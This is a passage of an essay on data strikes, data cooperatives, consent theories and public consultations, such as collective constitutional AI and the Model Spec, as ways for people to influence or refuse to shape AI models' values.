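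Opposing strikes work differently, because people who leave don't add competing data. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer B, 40 prefer A, and 20 on each side leave. B's share rises from 60 to 67 percent, because A's side loses half of its members and B's side loses only a third.

### What makes a strike difficult

Free riding is an old problem for unions, and it is worse for people who want to change a model's values. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard economic argument. Let S be the benefit that a member gets from the group's success, c the cost of joining, and γ the fraction of the benefit that outsiders also get. A self-interested person joins only if S − c is greater than γS, or

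S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the benefit is measured from 0 to 1 and the burden of joining is 0.1. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining makes sense once S is above 0.2. If they get 90 percent, S would have to be above 1, which is impossible. A chatbot's values are close to this second case, because a strike that improves its answers about dying improves them for everyone who uses it.

Joining is easier to justify when members give up little. Turning off the training setting in ChatGPT takes a few seconds and leaves the chatbot as useful as before. If that reduces c to 0.01, joining makes sense once S is above 0.1, even when outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit. The group still has to reach that level of success first, so it needs some early members who join out of conviction or because someone pays them.

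The developer can also replace what the strikers withhold. Cianfarani and Cohen acknowledge that their analysis omits this, and suggest that a developer might collect new data similar to what it deleted. It could also hire other raters, have a model choose between answers, or use reposts of the missing text. The earlier InstructGPT results suggest that other raters could often replace those on strike.

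A website can sometimes reverse a data strike. After the programming forum Stack Overflow announced an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The site restored posts and suspended some of them. Public archives also held copies of the old answers.

Groups that withhold data have the most leverage when the data is hard to replace and the developer can see what it has lost. Medical publishers may be in this position, given the gains that Fan and colleagues measured when they added large medical sites to the training data. Nurses who write about how to comfort a family have less leverage. If they withheld their writing, a chatbot might answer such questions less kindly, but a developer that tests mainly for correct answers might not notice.

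The strike may also remove the strikers' own values from the model. In the earlier example, 60 raters prefer B and 40 prefer A. If 20 of A's supporters strike because they dislike how the chatbot talks to families, and the developer trains on the remaining ratings, B's share rises to 75 percent. With the same penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot would then give answer A in about one reply in 59,000, down from about one in 59. Unless the developer gives in or corrects for the missing raters, the strikers have made the chatbot worse by their own standards.

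A group that strikes because it wants a model to reflect its values has to withhold the data that would teach the model those values. This is less of a problem for a group striking over pay or privacy, which can win without changing the model's outputs. A group that wants its values reflected would do better to strike briefly, before a training run, and offer the data back on stated terms.

### Bargaining over data

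To offer its data on terms, a group needs someone who can speak for it. Vincent and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for data unions, which would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the people whose data the companies use. In a data cooperative, members pool their data or the rights to it and decide together who may use it and for what. Hospice nurses could form a cooperative, keep their ratings in a shared archive, and license the ratings only to developers that accept their conditions.

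| Approach | What the group holds back | What it might win | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | New data, old data or both | A change in the company's conduct | It stays out, if the strike works |
| Guild or union | Its members' work | Rules in an employment contract | It depends on the contract |
| Data cooperative | Its members' pooled data | Payment, or limits on use | It goes in on agreed terms |
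| Publisher's licence | Permission to use its archive | Payment to the publisher | It goes in |

A cooperative could reduce free riding by paying only its members, which brings γ close to zero for the paid part of the benefit. It could also employ someone to check how a developer uses the data, which few individuals can afford. But the cooperative has little to sell if the developer already has its members' old posts, or if enough similar people contribute their data for free without joining.

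The Writers Guild of America, a well-organised union of film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. One of its demands was that studios should not train AI on its members' scripts. The guild did not win this ban. The agreement that ended the strike only preserves its right to argue that such training is prohibited by the contract or by law. The agreement does prevent studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and studios must tell writers when material they give them was produced by AI.

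The guild had much more bargaining power than a group of bloggers. The studios needed new scripts and could not easily replace the writers, because most experienced screenwriters belong to the guild and it penalises those who write for struck companies. But its power came mainly from withholding future work rather than data. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so the writers could not withdraw existing scripts. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also took no part in the negotiations.

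Publishers have had more success in getting developers to pay, as the licences mentioned earlier show, because they own large archives and can block crawlers from them. But if the nurse's newspaper sells a licence to its archive, her comment about hospice beds is included, whether or not she would have agreed to the price.

A cooperative could ask for more than money. The nurses might require a developer to keep their ratings identifiable so that members can withdraw them later, or to test each new model on questions about dying and show the nurses the results. These terms would keep the nurses' views in the model and let them check whether it had learned those views.

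## Deciding what is owed to people who refuse

A cooperative of nurses can bargain only with a developer that needs their data. A developer that can manage without it may still owe something to people who refuse, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about what. Some think nobody may use a person's data without her consent. Others think individual control is the wrong remedy, because data about one person reveals so much about others. A third, democratic view is that a fair collective decision binds everyone it covers, including people who took no part in it.

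### Asking each person

The legal scholar Alan Westin gave the consent view its best-known form in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which describes privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". On this view, the nurse doesn't have to show that training on her chats would harm her. Using them without asking wrongs her anyway, just as reading her diary would, even if the reader never told anyone.

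A consent rule protects people whose reasons seem odd to everyone else, because nobody weighs their objections against the benefits of using their data. A court that weighed the nurse's objection against the benefits of a better chatbot would probably rule against her if she couldn't explain it. Medical research already follows a consent rule, so a patient may refuse to join a trial even if it could save many lives.

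The main objection is that data often concerns several people. When the nurse told a chatbot about the man with the rare illness and his two daughters, four people had a stake in that conversation. She could hardly discuss her work if all four had to consent, but requiring only her consent would leave the people she described unprotected.

The nurse's right to withhold her own data doesn't let her stop others from offering theirs. The consent view therefore gives her a strong claim that developers shouldn't use her data, but no veto over a model they build from other nurses' writing.

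### What other people reveal about her

Refusing to disclose something doesn't stop a company from working it out. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) gives the example of the American retailer Target. Some customers had disclosed their pregnancies by joining Target's baby shower registry. Analysts studied what these women bought, then looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases.

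Suppose 20,000 customers are pregnant, 1,000 of them joined the registry, and the pattern identifies 70 percent of the rest. Target has identified 13,300 women who had not told it they were pregnant. If one woman had stayed off the registry, Target would have found almost the same pattern in the other 999. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose determine what can be inferred about everyone. The more representative those people are, the less anyone else achieves by refusing.

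Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth describe a related case in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study would have cost him this money whether or not he took part, so Dwork and Roth conclude that it did not breach his privacy. Differential privacy ensures that taking part makes little difference to what happens to him, but it doesn't protect him from harm caused by the findings. The findings might also help him if they lead him to stop smoking.

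Like the smoker, the nurse could be harmed by conclusions drawn from other people's data. Suppose a model learns from other nurses' writing that people who describe grief in a certain way often leave the profession within two years. A hospital that uses the model to screen job applications might reject her because she describes grief that way, even though the developer never trained on her writing. Achieving both non-use and non-influence would not have protected her.

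Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent. In medicine, researchers ask patients for consent only after an ethics board has decided that a study's benefits justify its risks. With data, consent has often been the only safeguard, so a company that obtains it can do almost anything. If the nurse's complaint is about what the hospital infers, she needs a rule on how employers may use such models, one that protects her whether or not she contributed data.

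### The case against individual control

Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that data law concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data, and neglects the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who resembles her.

She imagines a company that sells police a tool for recognising gang tattoos. In one version, the tool learns from photographs of prisoners, including a man named Adam. Police then use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, that would probably protect Ben too. In the other version, Adam regrets his time in a gang and gladly posts a photo of his tattoo on an app, hoping to help identify other members. His consent is fully valid, but the police still detain Ben.

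Individual refusal can also harm other people. Viljoen's example is a public water authority in a drought-prone region that records each household's water use so it can share supplies fairly. A resident who objects achieves nothing by withholding her readings, because the authority can estimate them from similar households nearby. But if many people refuse, the authority's plans get worse for everyone, especially the poor districts where water is most likely to run out. A private company might collect the same readings to sell bottled drinks or to inform insurers. A consent rule would treat the company and the authority alike, although their purposes are different and only the authority answers to voters.

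Viljoen would therefore have democratic institutions decide what data to collect from a whole population and for what purposes. She accepts that some of this collection may be compulsory. Individuals would keep some rights, including protection against being singled out from aggregate data and control over biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, but neither of these would let Cate keep her household out of the collection.

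A majority could force disclosure on a minority with good reason to hide, such as migrants who fear deportation. Compulsion is also less reliable for learning people's values than for measuring their water use. A water meter gives the same reading whether or not the resident approves of it, but a nurse forced to rate an AI's answers can click at random.

Viljoen's criticism of individual control doesn't give chatbot companies a reason to ignore opt-outs. She defends compulsory collection only where it serves public ends and a legitimate collective decision has set its purposes and conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like the bottled drinks company than the water authority, because no electorate chose their aims.

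### Decisions that bind people who stay away

People who disagree about what is right still have to share laws, and now they share some AI models too. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that giving everyone an equal say is how people can publicly treat one another as equals despite their disagreement. On this reasoning, someone who disregards the result puts her own judgment above everyone else's. A law therefore applies even to people who stayed home on election day, because they had the same chance to vote as everyone else.

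The philosopher Iason Gabriel has applied a similar idea to AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People might accept the outcome of such a process even if they would have chosen other principles.

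Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a well-known objection to the idea that benefiting from a shared scheme obliges people to contribute to it. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each resident one day a year to run it with music and stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick argues that you still don't have to give up your day when it comes, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. Defenders of such duties usually reply that they fall only on people who willingly accept the benefits. That reply would not cover a patient whose doctor used a chatbot without telling her.

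Nozick's example concerns a duty to contribute, which is different from having to accept a result. People can decline to vote and still be bound by the new government's laws. Even in Australia, where voting is compulsory, a citizen can hand in a blank ballot. A fair public process might similarly decide that a hospital's chatbot should mention hospice care to every family. The nurse would have to accept that decision, but she wouldn't therefore owe the developer her ratings. States do compel contributions such as taxes, but under laws that voters can change.

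The democratic view also requires that a fair collective procedure actually exist. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that documents such as Claude's constitution don't come from any democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes about their meaning. Until that changes, developers can't claim that people who abstained are bound by a fair collective decision.

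### When staying counts as agreeing

A developer might reply that people who keep using its products have accepted its rules. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even by travelling on its roads, silently consents to its laws. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared Locke's argument to saying that a man aboard a ship freely accepts the captain's authority, even though others carried him on board asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

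Silence can express consent in the right conditions. If a manager asks a meeting whether anyone objects to moving it to Tuesday, and nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know their consent is being sought, have a definite period in which to object, can object easily, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

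| Person | Knows someone is asking? | Definite time to object? | Easy to object? | Little to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude user who answered the 2025 pop-up | Yes, if she read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ChatGPT user who has never opened the settings | Often not | No | Yes, once she finds the switch | Yes |
| A blogger with no rule against AI crawlers | Often not | No | It depends on the hosting service | Usually |
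| A patient whose discharge letter a chatbot drafted | No | No | No | It depends on the hospital |

Hume's passenger could at least leave the ship, though he would drown. The patient may never have used a chatbot, in which case she has no account to close and no service to give up. If nothing she could do would count as leaving, her staying isn't evidence that she agrees.

Hume thought that people owe their governments obedience because society couldn't survive without it, and that consent has little to do with the matter. Likewise, the patient's lack of consent doesn't prove that the hospital must stop using chatbots. The hospital has to justify them in another way, for example by showing that letters have become clearer and that a doctor checks each one.

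### Leaving and keeping a say

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse, which he called "exit", and complaining from within, which he called "voice". Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. For example, when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most demanding critics.

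Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. Those parents live among people educated in the public schools, so a decline in the schools still affects them. They have stopped contributing to a public good but cannot stop consuming it. The nurse is in the same situation if she withholds her writing and ratings but works in a hospital where everyone else uses a chatbot.

At present, a person who withdraws her data also loses her say, because the data was her way of influencing the model. A developer could instead stop training on her data but let her vote on the model's rules. The model can still affect her, so she has as much reason to want that vote as someone who supplied 300 ratings.

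Contributors may find it unfair that she gets an equal vote when they did the work, but the vote isn't a payment for data. Democracies don't give extra votes to people who pay more tax, because a law can affect people who pay none. More people will probably withhold their data if there is no penalty for it, and the developer would lose some useful material. But it would also have better grounds for saying that the remaining contributors had chosen to take part.

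### Two public consultations

Huang and colleagues ran the American consultation whose 75 principles Sana and colleagues later used as a test. For the consultation, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 adults in 2023 how a chatbot should behave. A survey company matched them to the American population by age, gender, income and region, but its system couldn't match them by race.

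The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This was practical, but it denied a say to people who may be exposed to chatbots without knowing much about them. Huang and colleagues cite a March 2023 survey in which only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it.

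Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and suggestions that training on principles couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report crimes. That left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

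group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. The researchers chose this cutoff because it let in 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72 and narrowly failed. The groups' sizes don't affect the score, so a small group can block a statement that a large one strongly supports, but only if its members take part. If nobody from the second group had taken part, the same statement would have scored 0.90 and passed.

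About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well at mathematics and language. On political surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every American political group, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. People who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want it to repeat their own opinions.

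Anthropic adopted only one of these principles in its later models, while OpenAI tied public input more closely to its current rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

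Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the Model Spec. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the model had itself learned from data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that aren't in the document. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

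Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to a summary by the news site LLMBase, it clarified a rule on political content, refused to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a decision on erotica. OpenAI had a reason to overrule participants in such cases, because someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see the danger of a chatbot writing a million personalised political messages.

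OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. The public can advise OpenAI but has no vote on changes. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

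OpenAI's method has another drawback for someone who refuses to supply preference data. Ranking answers and explaining the rankings produces preference data, which OpenAI has published for other researchers to use. Voting on statements, as in the Anthropic project, reveals less about a person's conversations, although the researchers published those votes too, without names.

### Representatives and recorded refusals

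The nurse could have a say without giving a developer her own opinions if someone else spoke for her. Her professional association might elect a delegate by secret ballot to negotiate with the developer over how chatbots talk about dying. But a delegate for all nurses might not speak for those who refuse, and people refuse for very different reasons. A few panel members drawn by lot from everyone who has opted out would represent them better than one spokesperson.

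Direct votes are another possibility, but their outcome can depend heavily on how abstentions are counted, as it did at Facebook. From 2009 the company let users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to follow the result if 30 percent of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed the company's latest changes. Because the voters were less than 0.1 percent of Facebook's billion users, the company in effect counted everyone who abstained as a supporter and went ahead with the changes, one of which abolished the votes.

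Elected legislatures already represent people who don't use a product, but in the United States, McMullan and Frazier expect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to limit what legislators can do. They argue that an AI constitution partly expresses its authors' values, so a law that dictated those values would probably be invalid. Legislators could probably still make companies publish their constitutions, because that would require only factual disclosure. By the same reasoning, Congress might be able to require developers to report how many people had opted out.

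A person who wants neither a delegate nor a vote can still ask the developer to record her refusal. In the Anthropic project, "pass" worked somewhat like this, because people who passed on a statement still counted in its score, unlike those who stayed away. Suppose that, for the statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other, the remaining 20 percent of the second group all passed. Their passes held its score at 0.72, and it failed. If they had stayed away, everyone left in their group would have agreed, and the statement would have succeeded with a score of 0.90.

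A record of refusals is much weaker if it has no consequences. Nevada lets voters choose "None of These Candidates", and in 2014 that option came first in the Democratic primary for governor, but the candidate in second place won the nomination. A developer could give refusals more force by setting a threshold beforehand. For instance, if more than a fifth of the people it invited recorded an objection to the chatbot advising families on a subject, the developer might have to publish a justification or have the chatbot decline to give that advice. The nurse would only have to register her refusal, without rating any answers.

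### Models that fit one person

If each person could have a model with her own values, people would have less to fight over. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found plenty of disagreement in what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, but only 49 percent made it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers, and people disagreed openly about safety restrictions.

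A model can't fit someone's values without learning something about them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a questionnaire with 57 items, in which people rate how much they resemble various described characters. The answers give a score for each of 19 values, relative to the person's own average. When the person asks for advice, another model judges whether each value is irrelevant to the question (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system then calculates

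priority = person's score × relevance to the question

and tells the chatbot to follow the two values with the highest priority.

Suppose the nurse scores 1.2 for caring about those close to her, 0.5 for independent thought, 0.9 for achievement and −0.6 for tradition. She asks the chatbot whether her mother should continue treatment. Caring and independence are central to the question, so their priorities equal their full scores. Tradition is partly relevant, so its priority is −0.3, and achievement is irrelevant, so its priority is 0. The chatbot therefore gives most weight to caring and independence. The system also signals to the chatbot that tradition matters little to her.

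Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 contrasting profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, using 1,501 invented dilemmas. The chatbot's answers matched people's profiles better than when it received the whole profile at once, only their age, gender, ethnicity and politics, or no information about them. The researchers measured which values the answers expressed, not whether people found the advice more helpful. The method worked least well for values such as power and achievement.

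To fit a person's values more closely, the chatbot needs to know more than a few demographic facts, but it needs only a small part of her profile for each answer. The nurse's phone could store her questionnaire answers and send just the relevant values. Over many conversations, the developer could still reconstruct most of her profile unless it deleted what she sent. The developer could also guess her values from old chats without a questionnaire, but it would be building the kind of simulated stand-in that a person who refuses has reason to reject.

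Even perfect personalisation would leave some decisions to be made for everyone. OpenAI divides its rules into hard limits, which users can't change, and defaults, which they can. People who disclose nothing get the defaults, so a developer should choose the defaults with those people especially in mind. Personalisation also doesn't help a patient who has never used a chatbot. If her doctor's AI assistant matches the doctor's values, the letter it drafts for her will reflect those values.

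### What a designer has to choose

A developer first has to decide whose agreement it needs. It should ask users before training on their chats and ratings, because it can easily reach them and many don't know that an opt-out setting exists, so their silence is a poor sign of consent. Asking everyone who wrote published text is impractical, but the developer should at least obey every opt-out notice it can detect.

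Models can still infer things about people who withhold consent, so the developer also has to decide what its models may guess. A ban on guessing a job applicant's health, for example, would equally protect people who share their data and people who refuse. It would occasionally block a useful guess, such as an early warning of illness, so the developer might allow such guesses when the person asks for them.

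The developer also has to decide whom to consult. Inviting only users or contributors is cheaper, and their answers may be better informed. But if people are being consulted because a model affects them, the developer should also invite patients, pupils and others who encounter it only through someone else's use. Some will need an explanation of what a chatbot is before they can answer, which costs more than screening them out. The developer should count people who declined separately from people who never replied, because the second group may include many who would have taken part if they had understood the invitation.

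The hardest choice is how much power to give the result. A company that can reject any proposal can stop a popular but dangerous rule, and OpenAI's caution about political messages shows why it might want to. But it can also reject proposals that are merely inconvenient. One reasonable division would let a public body decide the defaults, which users can change for themselves, while the company controls the hard limits and publishes its reasons whenever it overrules a public proposal on them.

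Finally, the developer must decide what people lose by refusing. It can reasonably tailor the chatbot more closely to people who complete a questionnaire, because it needs their answers to do so. It has no such reason to take away chat history or other features that work without training on the person's data. The nurse should also be able to tell the chatbot what matters to her family for use in a single conversation, and have the company delete it afterwards.
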